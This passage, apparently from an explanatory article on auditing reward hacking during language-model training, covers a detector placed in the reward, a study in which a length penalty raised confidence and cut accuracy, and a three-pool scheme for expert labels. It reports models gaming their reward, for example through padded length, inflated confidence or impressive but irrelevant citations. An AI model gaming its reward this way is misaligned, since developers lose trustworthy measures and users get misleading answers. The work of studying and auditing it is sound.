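This is good evidence that a detector in the reward can help, because it comes from separate tests and not from the Auditor's own scores. But gaming was still nearly five times as common as before training. Beigi and colleagues argue that the Auditor can safely stay frozen because it was trained on a Hacker's attempts to evade it, but new tricks might still emerge in a longer training run.

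The method also seems less suited to misleading citations. The Auditor learns what genuine responses look like mainly from responses that people preferred. Beigi and colleagues checked these responses against other measures of quality, but acknowledge that the method may miss failures caused by faults in the preference data. If raters prefer answers with impressive but irrelevant evidence, the data has this kind of fault. Expert labels could help correct it, but they would then be part of the reward and could no longer serve as an independent audit.

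### Whether a repair moves the problem elsewhere

Removing one fault from the reward may lead the model to exploit another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model with a penalty for long answers, a common remedy for reward models that favour length. Average length fell from 204 tokens to 170, as intended. But the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, fell from 56% to 41%. Its accuracy on a multiple-choice test and its sycophancy did not change.

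Across four runs of each setting, both confidence and TriviaQA accuracy stayed at their original levels without the penalty, so the penalty caused the rise in confidence and the loss of accuracy. It is less certain that the model was exploiting confidence instead of length, because that rise was small and shorter answers may also have left the model less room to work things out. Either way, the loss of accuracy would be serious for a developer.

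Lamparth and colleagues also proved that tests on a fixed set of outputs cannot distinguish a successful reward repair from one that moves the problem or overcorrects, even if the tester knows the true quality of every output. In their proof, four starting models give the same results on the fixed set but respond differently to training with the repaired reward. The developer needs to know what the model will produce after that training, which can't be determined from how the new reward scores old outputs.

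An audit after a repair therefore needs outputs from the repaired model and should also measure features that the repair did not target. For example, if experts found unsupported citations of government reports and the developer penalised them, the model might cite long academic papers instead or stop giving citations for its weakest claims. Lamparth and colleagues recommend measuring at least length, confidence and sycophancy. An audit of citations might also measure the number of citations, the types of source, the share of claims with no citation, and how often the model declines to answer.

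Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published repair methods, and none came with enough evidence to rule out substitution. Even thorough measurement can rule it out only for the features measured. Expert checks of support on fresh outputs are less limited, because any claim the experts recognise as unsupported counts against the model, whatever kind of source it cites.

### Three pools of labels

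Researchers who study reward hacking often keep one measure out of training. Mahmoud and colleagues used their panel of three stronger judge models only for evaluation. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family score outputs every 20 steps, and a growing difference between their scores is the sign of reward hacking. A fixed bias in either judge cannot make the difference grow. But if the stronger judge's verdicts affected the reward, training could increase that judge's errors, and the difference would no longer be a reliable sign of reward hacking.

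An expert support audit can apply the same principle by dividing its labels into three pools. Except for the repair pool, whose size is a judgment, the sizes below follow from the earlier calculations for six audits during training and a release audit that can detect a 5-point gap.

| Pool | Labels | Who sees the verdicts | What it can validly claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair | 400 | Developers see everything | Which faults the model has, with examples |
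| Stopping | 900, plus about 120 for confirming warnings | The group that decides on pauses sees the gap | How large the gap was at a checkpoint chosen in advance |
| Sealed | 469 | Nobody, until the release checkpoint is final | How large the gap is in the release model |

The repair pool can include outputs that developers picked because they looked suspicious. If experts checked a random sample, developers can also use the pool to get an unbiased estimate of support before the repair. They cannot use it to measure how much the model improved after the repair, because they chose the repair to fix those outputs. Labels from this pool may enter the reward if necessary.

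The developer uses the stopping pool to measure the gap at each scheduled audit, under warning and pause rules fixed in advance. Each estimate is valid when experts produce it, as long as the outputs are fresh. If the developer later picks the checkpoint with the best result, that result becomes too favourable. The results of a run that passed every audit are also slightly too favourable as a group, because a run with the same true gap but unluckier estimates would have stopped.

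Experts can't label the release model's outputs before the model exists, so the developer sets aside unused prompts and some of the experts' time for the sealed pool. The developer can also store outputs from the starting checkpoint on the same prompts without showing them to anyone. At the end, experts can check the early and late outputs together in random order, which gives a sealed estimate of how much the gap has grown.

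The developer should assign prompts to the pools at random before training starts and keep near-duplicates in the same pool. Otherwise a repair based on one prompt could improve the model's answer to a similar prompt in the sealed pool without improving its citations in general. None of the stopping or sealed prompts should appear in the training data.

Medical regulators have dealt with this problem for longer. Guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on testing software that finds abnormalities on medical images discourages companies from testing a retrained algorithm on old cases. A company that wants to reuse cases should draw them at random from a growing collection, set a small limit on how often it uses each one, and find new readers for each study. A "firewall" should prevent the algorithm's developers from seeing anything beyond summary results. The company should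 also log who accessed the data, under what test conditions, and with what results.

The guidance also recommends reporting results separately for reused and new cases, which an auditor can do after a repair. Suppose experts find support in 85% of 200 fresh outputs on the old repair prompts but only 72% of 200 on new prompts. The difference is more than three standard errors, so the repair probably worked better on the prompts developers saw than on similar ones. The new prompts could also have been harder to begin with, so the auditor should compare each group's results with those from before the repair.

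Using separate experts for each pool helps because experts remember what they have seen. Someone who has spent a month helping developers remove misleading government reports may look for those reports in the sealed outputs and miss a newer trick. That expert may also mention a sealed prompt to a developer. Specialised fields may not have enough experts for three groups, in which case it is best to keep the sealed group separate and let the other two overlap. If the reward includes expert verdicts, the sealed group should also spend longer on each output, since new experts given the same twenty minutes may make the same mistakes as those who supplied the verdicts.

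If the release model fails the sealed audit, the developer can open the pool, study the failures and use them for repairs. The next release candidate needs new prompts, outputs and labels. The developer also has to count the attempts, because the allowed error rate should cover all of them together, as it does for a series of audits. Experts may find a problem in a sealed sample that is too dangerous to leave until release, such as a fabricated drug dose from a model already in use. They should report it at once, and the auditor should record the breach and replace the affected part of the pool.
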